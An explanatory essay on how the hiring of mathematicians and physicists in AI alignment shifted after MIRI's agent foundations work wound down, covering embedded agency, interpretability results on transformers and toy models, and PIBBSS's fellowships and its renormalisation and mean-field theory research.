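# Mathematicians and physicists in interpretability and singular learning theory after the decline of agent foundations

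## What mathematicians did in AI alignment before 2020, and what it means to replace that demand

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, including systems more capable than their makers. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) called a smarter-than-human system aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. At the time, nobody knew what kind of program such a system would be, and much of the field's technical work consisted of definitions and theorems.

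The systems that arrived were neural networks. A neural network turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Its parameters are the stored numbers, billions in a large model, that determine what the arithmetic does. Its activations are the temporary numbers that the layers produce for a particular input. To train a network, engineers choose a loss, a score for how wrong the outputs are, and a computer changes the parameters in small steps to lower it. Nobody writes down the procedure that the trained network follows. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover it by explaining the network's behaviour through the computations its parts carry out.

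Agent foundations is an older line of mathematical and philosophical research on what agents, goals, beliefs and decisions are. Its results are meant to hold for any advanced AI, and it does not start from neural networks. Until about 2020, theory-inclined researchers in AI alignment usually worked on agent foundations. These are people trained mainly in mathematics, theoretical physics or logic who prefer to produce definitions, theorems and models. Their main employer was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. According to MIRI (2024), it began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and its agent foundations team closed in 2024. In the same years, interpretability teams and mathematical programmes such as singular learning theory began hiring people with similar training. Singular learning theory is a theory of statistical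 learning for models in which many parameter settings give the same behaviour. Whether these newer employers made up for the lost posts depends a good deal on what the lost work was like.

### A world that contains the agent

Standard models of rational choice place the agent outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei watches the screen, presses buttons, and can hold every possible version of the game in his head. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. His mathematical counterpart is AIXI, an ideal agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations and gives a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so shorter programs count for more. It drops the programs that contradict what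 it has seen and takes the action with the highest expected reward over the rest.

A real machine is more like Emmy, who lives inside the environment she is trying to change. She is smaller than that environment, so she cannot store even one complete hypothesis about it. Her own decision is also part of the world she is reasoning about. AIXI does not model an agent like her, because it considers only computable environments and is itself uncomputable, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI.

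The difficulty appears even in an easy choice. Suppose a program designed to get as much money as possible can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It has access to its own source code and searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. Demski and Garrabrant show that, given enough time to search, this program always takes the 5.

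Let P be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". If P had a proof, the agent would find it and take the 5. The first half of P would then be true. The second half would also be true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of P would make P true, and the agent's own proof system can show this. By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P" can also prove P. The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5 instead of the $10. A little uncertainty does not reliably prevent this, because an agent that is 95% sure it is in this situation can make the same mistake when reasoning about that case.

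The banknote example matters to Demski and Garrabrant because it shows that a definition is missing. To choose well, an agent must evaluate what would happen if it acted otherwise, and nobody had a satisfactory account of what that means for a program that can deduce its own action.

### What a finished result looks like

Researchers did solve some problems of this kind. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) addresses a problem game theorists had known by that name since 1993, in which several learning agents share a world and each tries to predict the others. An agent that learns by Bayes' rule can only come to believe something it gave some probability at the start. Each agent therefore needs an initial list of strategies that includes the ones the others actually use, and those strategies are themselves the best responses to beliefs of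 the same sort.

A short list of strategies can include a best response to every mixture of the strategies on it. One example comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. If the list consists of all strategies of the form "cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, then defect for ever", the best response to any mixture of them has the same form. This is no longer true if the list also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move.

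The 2016 solution relies on a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs. A program can query it about whether some program outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and the second program may also use the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were less than 1/2, then 1 − q would be more than 1/2 and the oracle would always have to answer yes, so q would be 1. If q were more than 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer no, so q would be 0. Only q = 1/2 is consistent, so the oracle avoids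 the paradox by answering yes or no with equal probability.

Leike and colleagues used this device to construct a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to a wide range of beliefs about the class. They also proved that agents of a certain randomised type end up close to a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing strategy alone, even if the players start without knowing the game's rules. A computer can approximate the oracle ever more closely, but it cannot determine how close the approximation is at any point. Nine years later, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) found in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that Leike and colleagues had not fully stated or solved the original 1993 version of the problem, and supplied a solution.

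Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, produced a similar result on how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted. They treat each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and require that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profit at limited risk. They give an algorithm that meets this requirement and derive many good properties from the requirement. For instance, the algorithm learns to put about 10% on the claim that a far-off digit of π is a 7, provided those digits are hard to predict. They called the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The work involved no experiments or trained model, and a logician or a probabilist would recognise it as ordinary research.

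### Why MIRI wanted mathematicians, and why it stopped expanding

The case for hiring mathematicians began with the limits of testing. Soares and Fallenstein cite a 2002 experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm had to design an oscillator. It turned the circuit board's tracks into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. If a simple search can surprise its designers like this, they argued, nobody should trust a smarter-than-human system merely because it behaved well in trials. They concluded that someone has to state exactly what problem the system is supposed to solve. Their example was Claude Shannon's 1950 description of how a computer could in principle play perfect chess. No machine could run his full procedure, but practical chess programs built on its concepts.

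MIRI's hiring reflected this argument. In an essay on its approach, MIRI wrote that it selected researchers for "proficiency in mathematics and computer science". In a notice, MIRI (2014) said it was seeking mathematical researchers "as always", and required them to attend a workshop before applying. MIRI's *Seeking Research Fellows in Type Theory and Machine Self-Reference* (2016) advertised a job building theorem provers that could reason about systems like themselves, with a preference for applicants who knew languages such as Agda, Coq or Lean, in which a computer checks proofs.

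This strategy works only if the theory is ready before the machines are, and MIRI's leaders came to think there was not enough time. As MIRI recounts it, agent foundations was its focus from 2013, but in 2017 its main effort moved to a new, engineering-heavy programme that it mostly kept private. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Nate Soares, then executive director, wrote that the newer programme, not agent foundations, had "largely failed", partly because it was moving too slowly. MIRI had enough support that year to skip its usual fundraiser, so money was not the problem. In the same update, MIRI picked out two pieces of theory as its most interesting public work of the year. These were Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents that does not take the boundary between agent and world as given, and infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed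 for reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the truth.

MIRI gave up on a different project in 2020 and kept its agent foundations team. The team stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, and MIRI made no effort to enlarge it. The prospect of a job there disappeared first, which mattered far more to a logician finishing a doctorate in 2021 than to someone already on the staff.

### Posts, people and three tests

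Demand here means the number of posts that employers want to fill and can pay for, which can move in the opposite direction from the number of people who want them. There were never many posts. In 2016 MIRI planned to grow its whole research team to between 13 and 17 people, some of them for machine-learning work. In 2024 yams (a forum handle), Jones and colleagues at the mentorship programme MATS reported many aspiring conceptual thinkers among applicants but few organisations keen to hire them. Most of the researchers they had in mind also run experiments, so the finding is only a rough guide to the market for pure theorists.

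An interpretability job that opened after MIRI stopped expanding could replace the lost demand in three senses. It passes the people test if it goes to someone who worked in agent foundations or would plausibly have tried to. It passes the skills test if the daily work uses what that person was trained to do, such as proving theorems or finding the right definition. It passes the questions test if the work addresses the problems studied in agent foundations, such as how an agent should reason about a world that contains it.

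The tests can give different results for the same post, as an invented case shows. Marta has a doctorate in provability logic, the branch of logic that includes Löb's theorem, and in 2016 she would have been a natural candidate for MIRI's self-reference post. In 2023 an interpretability team hires her. She writes Python, trains small networks and records which activations respond to which words. Her post passes the people test but fails the other two. It fails the skills test because she doesn't use her knowledge of provability. If her employer instead asked her to work out what a formal proof about a network's behaviour would have to contain, the post would pass the skills test. It would probably still fail the questions test, because she would be studying one trained network, not agents in general.

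*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) is an example of the opposite pattern. It builds directly on embedded agency and reflective oracles. Its agents predict their own actions along with the rest of the world, so two identical copies can find it rational to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Most of the 13 authors work at Google, and none lists MIRI as an affiliation. Work on the question therefore continued with other people, although their stated aim, better learning among many agents, is not quite the same as MIRI's. The 2025 repair of the grain of truth proof is harder to classify. Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, also co-wrote this one, by then at Anthropic and Median Group respectively. But it extends their work from nine years earlier, so it is poor evidence of what Anthropic employs Leike to do.

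### What each person would otherwise have done

The weakness of the people test is that it depends on what mathematicians would have done if MIRI had been hiring freely. If interpretability teams hire ten mathematicians in a year, but seven would have chosen interpretability anyway, the teams have made up for at most three lost places. A staff list would include all ten but wouldn't show how many would have chosen interpretability anyway.

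Job histories do not settle whether interpretability and singular learning theory replaced the earlier demand for mathematicians, because people adjust their plans long before they apply for jobs. A student who noticed in 2021 that agent foundations had few openings could learn to train networks instead, leaving no record of an application or rejection. Someone who left alignment for finance does not appear in surveys of alignment researchers, so those surveys overstate how well displaced theorists fared. Neural networks were also improving quickly in the same years, which gave mathematicians a reason to work on them regardless of what MIRI did. People also tend to make their career changes sound more deliberate in hindsight than they were.

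MIRI says it often sent researchers and engineers who did not fit its own unusual niches to apply to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation it had helped with office space. This is direct evidence that one employer passed candidates to another, though MIRI does not say how many went or how many were theorists. An application or public statement of plans made before a person changed direction is better evidence than a recollection, but for most of the people concerned no such record is public.

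## Early circuits research and its recruits from physics and mathematics, 2020 to 2023

Mechanistic interpretability grew out of work on networks that classify images. In 2020 the interpretability team at OpenAI, led by Chris Olah, identified small groups of connected neurons, which they called circuits, and worked out what some of them compute. A neuron here is a number inside the network that rises and falls with the input. Some neurons rise when the image contains a curve, and the researchers found similar curve detectors in the early layers of many networks. Olah later moved to Anthropic, an AI company founded in 2021, where his team turned to language models. Its first long paper on them, which used a lot of linear algebra but contained almost no theorems, appeared in December 2021, after MIRI had stopped enlarging its agent foundations team.

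### How attention splits into two tables

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token at every position. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each position, and each layer adds to these vectors. Attention layers move information from one position to another, and the MLP layers between them process each position separately. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied models with no MLPs and at most two attention layers. GPT-3, a large language model of the time, had 96 layers and used both kinds.

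An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. Engineers usually join the heads' results and multiply them by one large matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues split that matrix into one block per head, so that the layer's output is a sum of the heads' contributions. A researcher can then follow each contribution from the input tokens to the prediction.

Take a model with one attention layer and one head, and write t<sub>j</sub> for the token at position j. A matrix E turns a token into a vector, and a matrix U turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token. The head has a matrix V, which selects what to copy from a position, and a matrix O, which writes the copy somewhere else. A<sub>ij</sub> is the weight that the head gives to position j when it writes to position i. Multiplying everything out gives

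scores at position i = UE t<sub>i</sub> + Σ<sub>j</sub> A<sub>ij</sub> (UOVE) t<sub>j</sub>

The term UE involves only the current token, so it can capture only which token tends to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack". UOVE is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. It shows how much copying from one token raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. The weights A<sub>ij</sub>, which determine where the head copies from, come from another table of the same size, built from the head's two remaining matrices. Each additional head adds another term of the same form. The equation is exact except that it leaves out word order and some rescaling.

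With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage, Nanda and colleagues searched for the largest ones. Many described patterns such as "keep … in mind", where the head copies from "keep" to the position of "in" and raises the score of "mind". The algebra also implies a particular kind of mistake, because for a given source word, the head's effect is the product of a factor for the current word and a factor for the next word. If one head promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", the factors for "in", "at", "mind" and "bay" are all large, so the head must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The researchers often found such errors.

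The step from a table to a plain description of what a head does was less reliable. To count the heads that mainly copy tokens, the researchers computed eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue of UOVE means that some combination of tokens raises its own scores, and by this measure 10 of the 12 heads in one model were copiers. But a made-up table with rows (−1, −3) and (2, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, both positive, even though its first token lowers its own score. The researchers knew the test could fail and wrote that they had found no fully robust definition of copying. Someone from agent foundations might have enjoyed searching for the right definition, but they kept the imperfect measure and moved on to other questions.

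A second attention layer lets a model more easily repeat phrases from earlier in a text. If a text mentions "Neel Nanda" and later has "Neel" again, a single layer has trouble predicting "Nanda" because the vector at the earlier "Nanda" holds no record of the word before it. In a two-layer model, a head in the first layer adds that record to each position. A head in the second layer can then find the position whose previous word was "Neel" and copy the word there. Anthropic's researchers called the second head an induction head and later found such heads in models with up to 13 billion parameters. In a 2023 interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda reported finding them in a 70-billion-parameter model too. Their presence in large models is the best evidence from these years that algebra on a toy model could reveal something about a large one.

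### Five features in two dimensions

The MLP layers were harder to understand, partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied a possible cause, called superposition. They used "feature" for a property of the input that a network represents, such as the mention of a particular person, and assumed that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. The researchers built small networks to see when this happens, and chose the features themselves so that they knew in advance what there was to find.

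Each toy network squeezes a list of features x into fewer numbers with a matrix W and then tries to restore it:

x′ = ReLU(W<sup>T</sup>Wx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of adjustable offsets. When the model had two dimensions to represent five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, training arranged the feature directions as a regular pentagon.

A simplified version, with arrows of length 1 and no offsets, shows why. Neighbouring arrows are 72° apart and the others are 144° apart. If one feature is active at strength 1, the network restores it correctly as 1. Its two neighbours should be 0, but each comes out as cos 72°, or about 0.31. The two far features come out as cos 144°, about −0.81, which ReLU turns into a correct 0. The total squared error is 2 × 0.31², or about 0.19. The alternative is to give two features a dimension each and drop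 the other three. The error is then 0 when the active feature is one of the two kept and 1 when it is one of the three dropped. This averages 0.6 over the five features, about three times the pentagon's error.

The advantage disappears if many features are active together. When all five have strength 1, the arrows cancel, every output is 0 and the error is 5, against 3 for dropping three features. Even with only two active features, if their arrows are 144° apart, the network outputs 0.19 for each instead of 1, and 0.62 for the inactive feature between them. Superposition still helps when features are sparse, because they rarely coincide. If each is active 5% of the time, two or more are active together in about 2% of cases. The trained networks improved on the simplified version by using slightly negative offsets to reduce the false 0.31 and longer arrows to compensate.

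Elhage, Hume and colleagues proved parts of this, including that superposition never lowers the loss without the ReLU. For two features in one dimension, they calculated the exact loss of each arrangement and showed that the best arrangement changes abruptly as the features' sparsity and relative importance vary. For anything larger, they relied mostly on experiments. In one experiment with 400 features and 30 dimensions, they measured the share of a dimension that each feature gets. This is the squared length of the feature's arrow divided by the sum of the squared projections of all the arrows onto its direction. For five features arranged in a pentagon, each share is 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), or 2/5, so together they exactly fill two dimensions. The trained features clustered at 2/5 and at the fractions for other shapes, such as 2/3 for a triangle and 3/4 for a tetrahedron.

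Several of these shapes are solutions to the Thomson problem of how electric charges settle on a sphere. Under simplifying assumptions, the network's loss becomes a version of that problem. The researchers suspected that the geometry was too elegant to be true of networks in general. The work would have suited a physicist better than a logician, because it involved a small model, an abrupt phase change and a simulation to check the calculation against.

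If large language models also rely on superposition, researchers have to recover the feature directions from the overlapping activity. Their main tool for this became the sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that splits a model's internal activity into many features, few of them active at once. It takes a vector of activations a, computes a longer list of non-negative numbers f<sub>1</sub>, f<sub>2</sub>, …, and rebuilds the vector as â = f<sub>1</sub>d<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub>d<sub>2</sub> + …, where each d is a direction learned in training. In a standard version, training minimises

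|a − â|² + α(f<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub> + …)

The first part penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once, with α setting the balance. For the pentagon, an ideal autoencoder would take in two numbers and return five, mostly zeros, with the five arrows as its directions. Nobody has a correct list of features for a real language model, so researchers judge whether the texts that activate each feature have something in common.

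Compressed sensing is a mature mathematical theory of recovering sparse lists from few measurements, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues acknowledged its connection to superposition. The connection did not lead to much demand for theorists. After the autoencoder approach had some early success, Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer, Interpretability* described superposition as "primarily an engineering challenge".

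### A network that adds by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reported the result most likely to please a pure mathematician in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer, this time with an MLP, to add two numbers modulo 113, as if on a clock with 113 hours, and then worked out how it did the addition.

The network places the number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency, and stores the cosine and sine of that angle. It does the same for b. Adding the numbers now means adding angles, and the attention and MLP layers do this with the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and its counterpart for sines. Finally, the network scores every candidate answer c by

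cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

which equals 1 only for the correct c.

One frequency would give the right answer, but by a tiny margin. At frequency 14, a candidate that is off by 8 scores 0.998. The network studied most closely added up the scores from five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. That same candidate scores −0.99 at frequency 35, so its total is far below the right answer's.

Nanda and colleagues noticed periodic patterns in the network's internal values, guessed the algorithm and then tested their guess. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's outputs, and replacing the outputs with this sum lowered the loss on unseen problems. Deleting the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while deleting all the others slightly improved it. This is strong experimental evidence about what the trained network computes. It does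 not prove that the network is right on every input, but a computer can check that directly because there are only 12,769 possible inputs.

The result also explained a puzzle known as grokking. The network was trained on 30% of the possible sums and soon got all of those right, but it failed on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when it suddenly began to generalise. Nanda and colleagues tracked how much the five frequencies contributed during training and found that the rotation method had been forming gradually before that improvement, which came while a penalty on large parameters was removing the memorised answers.

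*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the idea from addition to any finite group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways of shuffling five cards. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each operation so that combining operations corresponds to multiplying matrices. The proposed algorithm scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)<sup>−1</sup>. Standard theorems imply that the trace is largest when c is a followed by b, and the cosine scores are the special case where the operations are rotations. The paper tested experimentally whether networks use this algorithm. For the card shuffles, two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in one network's outputs. Networks trained from different random starting points learned different representations, so a complete analysis of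 one network does not establish the details of another.

Later work in this small field has become more mathematical, and its results less uniform. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), researchers proved that the Fourier solution, built from cosines and sines, maximises the margin between right and wrong answers. Others found that changing the training settings can produce a different mechanism. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) studied multiplication modulo a prime, where networks had seemed to use every frequency at once. Every non-zero number modulo a prime is a power of one fixed number, so multiplying two of them amounts to adding exponents. When the analysis used these exponents as coordinates, the network's method turned out to be sparse and familiar. An algebraist would think of that change of coordinates more quickly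 than most machine-learning engineers would.

This was the early work that made the most use of mathematical training, and little of it depended on the new jobs. Three of the five people behind the modular addition result were independent researchers, and the other two were at the University of California, Berkeley. The extension to groups came out of MATS.

### Who Anthropic hired

In July 2023 Olah publicly invited applications to Anthropic's interpretability team. Olah wrote that most of its members had earlier careers in other fields, and named physics, mathematics, biology, neuroscience, data visualisation and software engineering. A colleague added that three of Anthropic's seven founders had doctorates in physics. Neither said how many members of the interpretability team came from each field, so it is unclear whether it had one mathematician or several.

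The same round of posts included one from Adam Jermyn, who had switched from astronomy to AI interpretability about a year before. Jermyn studied the evolution of stars as a research fellow at the Flatiron Institute from 2019 to 2022, then became an independent researcher in AI interpretability and safety, according to the Simons Foundation's *Adam Jermyn, Ph.D*. His Cambridge doctorate in astronomy used statistical mechanics and fluid mechanics, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Adam Jermyn, PhD*. Josh Batson, another member of the team, has a mathematics doctorate from MIT but had moved into biological research before joining Anthropic, according to *Inside the Mind of an AI Model*, an episode of the podcast What's Your Problem.

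Neel Nanda, who worked on the attention paper, most resembles the people MIRI might once have recruited. In *About Me*, Nanda describes completing a pure mathematics degree at Cambridge in 2020 and interning at two trading firms. Three AI safety internships followed, including one on mathematical and theoretical work at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. Nanda then had several offers and chose to work on interpretability with Olah.

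There is no public sign that Jermyn or Batson applied to MIRI or meant to. Jermyn did have an interest in less mathematical alignment theory, having co-written *Conditioning Predictive Models* with the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, written while still at Anthropic, Nanda recalls having thought of the field as "people at MIRI prove theorems I guess" and having seen quantitative finance as the easy default. In the 2023 interview, Nanda spoke more bluntly of "random useless theorems". Nanda had already chosen interpretability when giving both accounts, and a well-funded MIRI with open positions might have looked more attractive in 2020. Still, finance, astronomy and biology are better guesses than agent foundations for what these three would otherwise have done. On the people test, they look more like new arrivals than displaced theorists,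 though they are a small sample of people whose careers happen to be public.

The result of the skills test is more mixed. Fluency in linear algebra, Fourier analysis and representation theory plainly helped people guess what a network was doing, but confirming the guess took code and experiments. In the advertisement that went with Olah's call, *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, Anthropic accepted a research record in any field but asked for some previous work on interpretability and required Python. It also warned applicants, "Every team member writes code, designs and runs experiments, and interprets results". The job would not have suited someone who wanted to work mainly on proofs. Nanda told The Inside View that people drawn to alignment by theoretical arguments often make the crucial mistake of forming elegant hypotheses on toy models and never checking them against real ones.

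The problems had also changed. On the podcast AXRP, Nanda described the core of the field as taking one trained network and understanding it, even if that takes a lot of time and effort. Demski and Garrabrant's puzzle about an agent that can deduce its own action does not arise for a network that adds modulo 113. The motives overlapped somewhat, since Soares and Fallenstein did not trust good behaviour in trials either. But they wanted the theory first, whereas Olah's team started with trained networks and tried to work out what they were doing.

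There were also few jobs. By Nanda's rough count, about five people worked on mechanistic interpretability when he became interested in it, and between 30 and 50 did by 2023, including independent researchers. Anthropic said in its advertisement that it would hire "a few people" over the next two or three months, after which hiring would probably slow while the team settled.

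## PIBBSS and the recruitment of natural and complex-systems scientists, from 2022

Anthropic's interpretability team hired people from other sciences, but it wanted them to have done some interpretability work first. In 2021 Nora Ammann and a colleague who goes by TJ started Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS), a programme for scientists who had not yet done any. Brains, ant colonies and economies all behave intelligently in some sense, and the founders thought people who study them might know things about intelligent systems that alignment researchers did not. Matthew Lutz, for instance, had studied the collective behaviour of army ants before becoming a fellow in 2023 and running experiments on whether groups of language models might show abilities that single models lack. The organisation has since renamed itself Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt),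 though its fellowship keeps the old name.

### Twelve weeks with a mentor

The fellowship lasts about three months and usually pairs each fellow with an experienced alignment researcher. Before the first fellowship, in summer 2022, fellows spent six weeks in a reading group on AI risk. During the summer they attended retreats outside Oxford and near Prague and received $3,000 a month. In its review of that summer, PIBBSS counted 20 fellows and 14 mentors. About five fellows came from philosophy, four from physics and the study of complex systems, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, and three from biology. The rest came from economics, chemistry and computational social science. PIBBSS did not list mathematics among the fellows' fields, and the closest field it listed was formal philosophy.

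The organisers thought 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows had made interesting progress. They also believed the fellowship had made a real difference to 12, many of whom had known little or nothing about AI risk before. Eight of the ten mentors who answered a survey considered it at least as good a use of their time as the alternative. These are the organisers' own judgements, made when they were applying for money to run the programme again. But they also acknowledged that fellows made little of their work public that summer, partly because academics tend to wait for a finished paper, and that the programme attracted few legal or political theorists.

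About five fellows worked on agent foundations. The organisers found that projects in this area, complex systems and digital minds made progress most consistently, because a decision theorist or an information theorist already shared much of the vocabulary. Projects on present-day machine learning were harder because applying ideas from a field such as evolutionary biology to a trained network required new concepts, and the fellows who managed it had mostly known some machine learning beforehand. So for a philosopher or physicist new to AI in 2022, agent foundations was easier to enter, even though MIRI was no longer adding places.

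For the second summer, in 2023, Ammann and Dušan Nešić accepted 18 fellows and paired them with 11 mentors, according to their review (Nora and Dusan, 2024). Everyone spent six weeks together in Prague. The typical fellow was now finishing a doctorate or working as a postdoc, with about three more years of research experience than the 2022 average. Fellows had to submit three written reports and present their work at a public symposium, and the organisers were much happier with the results than the year before.

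The subjects still ranged widely. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, worked out how courts could make AI developers liable for catastrophic risks. Nischal Mainali applied geometric methods from neuroscience to language models. Guillaume Corlouer simulated training on models with one or two parameters to test predictions from singular learning theory. The simulations agreed with the theory in some cases but appeared to conflict with it when training got stuck in certain regions.

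Martín Soto's project was pure agent foundations. Soto looked for an updateless decision rule, under which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned anything, including the results of its own calculations. Suppose a reliable predictor makes an offer about a far-off digit of π. If the digit is odd, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it is even, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid in the odd case. Before computing the digit, an agent that treats odd and even as equally likely expects to gain $4,950 from a policy of paying. Once it has worked out that the digit is odd, it expects that paying would only lose it $100.

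An updateless agent pays anyway. It is hard to say which of its own deductions the agent should ignore, since it needs some of them to choose a policy at all. Soto found an algorithm with many of the desired properties but not all the important ones, and worked out which of those properties conflict. Another 2023 fellow, Cecilia Wood, studied agents that can rewrite their own goals. One mentor reported learning from a fellow a new theorem about when an agent would choose to keep its way of making decisions. This was the sort of work MIRI had funded, and it passes both the skills test and the questions test.

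### Longer posts and a narrower subject

In January 2024 PIBBSS began taking on affiliates, researchers it supports for six months or more. In a fundraising appeal on the funding site Manifund, it estimated that one more fellow would cost about $30,000 for three months and an affiliate about $50,000 for six. By January 2025 it had supported about 50 fellows and had six affiliates. It paired senior theorists with machine-learning engineers because it thought a lack of engineering experience often kept such theorists out of alignment.

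The appeal also said that PIBBSS's staff agreed with MIRI that guarantees about very capable systems would require new concepts but, unlike MIRI, thought experiments on existing models would help to find them. They also criticised mechanistic interpretability, chiefly because its researchers did too little to rule out spurious explanations. This left a role for theorists who would study trained networks more rigorously than the interpretability teams did.

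PIBBSS hired Dmitry Vaintrob and Lauren Greenspan for the summer of 2024 to help set this direction. Vaintrob had been a pure mathematician at Berkeley, working in areas such as algebraic geometry and number theory, and Greenspan had a doctorate in high-energy physics. Both were already doing alignment research.

Ryan Kidd of MATS, who gave the appeal its first $25,000, worried about the change. Kidd wrote that large funders had moved away from agent foundations and interpretability towards more applied work. PIBBSS was one of the few places that supported people who connect theory with experiments, for whom MATS had found little demand. Kidd thought that more conventional interpretability might bring in more money, but that the field needed a home for "weird ideas". PIBBSS said in its review of the 2024 cohort that it wanted a better balance of research directions. The fellowship stayed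 broad, and its latest call invites linguists and ecologists as well as mathematicians, but the longer posts became much more specialised.

### Which details can be ignored

The first speciality was renormalisation, a method physicists use to relate descriptions of the same system at different scales. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) describes each step in two parts. Coarse-graining removes the finest details by averaging over them. Rescaling then adjusts the remaining quantities so that the coarser description still predicts the right large-scale measurements.

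A standard textbook example is a row of tiny magnets. Each magnet s points up (+1) or down (−1), and neighbours prefer to agree, so the probability of an arrangement is proportional to

exp(K(s<sub>1</sub>s<sub>2</sub> + s<sub>2</sub>s<sub>3</sub> + s<sub>3</sub>s<sub>4</sub> + …))

where K is the strength of the preference. To coarse-grain the row, a physicist removes every second magnet by adding up the probabilities for its two positions. The remaining magnets obey a formula of exactly the same form, with a new strength

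K′ = ½ ln cosh(2K)

If K starts at 1, repeated steps give 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and 0.01, so at a large enough scale the magnets hardly affect one another. A weak outside field that pushes every magnet upwards grows instead, nearly doubling in the first step and levelling off at about 7.4 times its original strength. Physicists call a quantity relevant if it grows under such steps and irrelevant if it shrinks. Someone describing the row from a distance has to keep the field but can drop K and calculate the small error this causes.

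Greenspan and colleagues want to do something similar for neural networks, by identifying which features matter at a chosen level of detail and bounding how much the discarded details could change the network's behaviour. Sparse autoencoders already hint at such levels. If researchers allow an autoencoder more features, a single "scientist" feature may split into separate ones for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer.

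Distance provides the scale for magnets, but a language model has several candidates, such as the length of a stretch of text or the strength of a pattern in the activations, and nobody has established which of them the model uses. Greenspan and colleagues offer a research plan and do not claim that networks are renormalisable in the strict sense. They have yet to supply the limit on discarded details, which is the part that matters most for safety because a dangerous behaviour could depend on something the summary left out.

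Still, the plan created a demand for physicists' specialist knowledge. In *Opportunity Space Renormalization for AI Safety*, from March 2025, PIBBSS asked for people who had used renormalisation to study critical phenomena, or had adapted it to real materials in condensed matter physics. The 2026 paper had 12 authors. Six worked at PrincInt, and the others were academics at places such as Queen Mary University of London and the Perimeter Institute in Canada.

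### One typical neuron

Mean-field theory, the second speciality, has produced a theorem. In the networks that Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, study, the output is an average over the N neurons of the last hidden layer:

f(x) = (1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> α<sub>i</sub> φ(ζ<sub>i</sub>(x))

Here φ(ζ<sub>i</sub>(x)) is the activation of neuron i on the input x, and α<sub>i</sub> is its weight in the output. Because the output is an average, a theorist can let N grow without limit and track the distribution of a typical neuron, much as a physicist describes a gas by the distribution of its molecules' speeds. This makes the equations far simpler, but they would be misleading if an infinitely wide network could learn things that no real network could.

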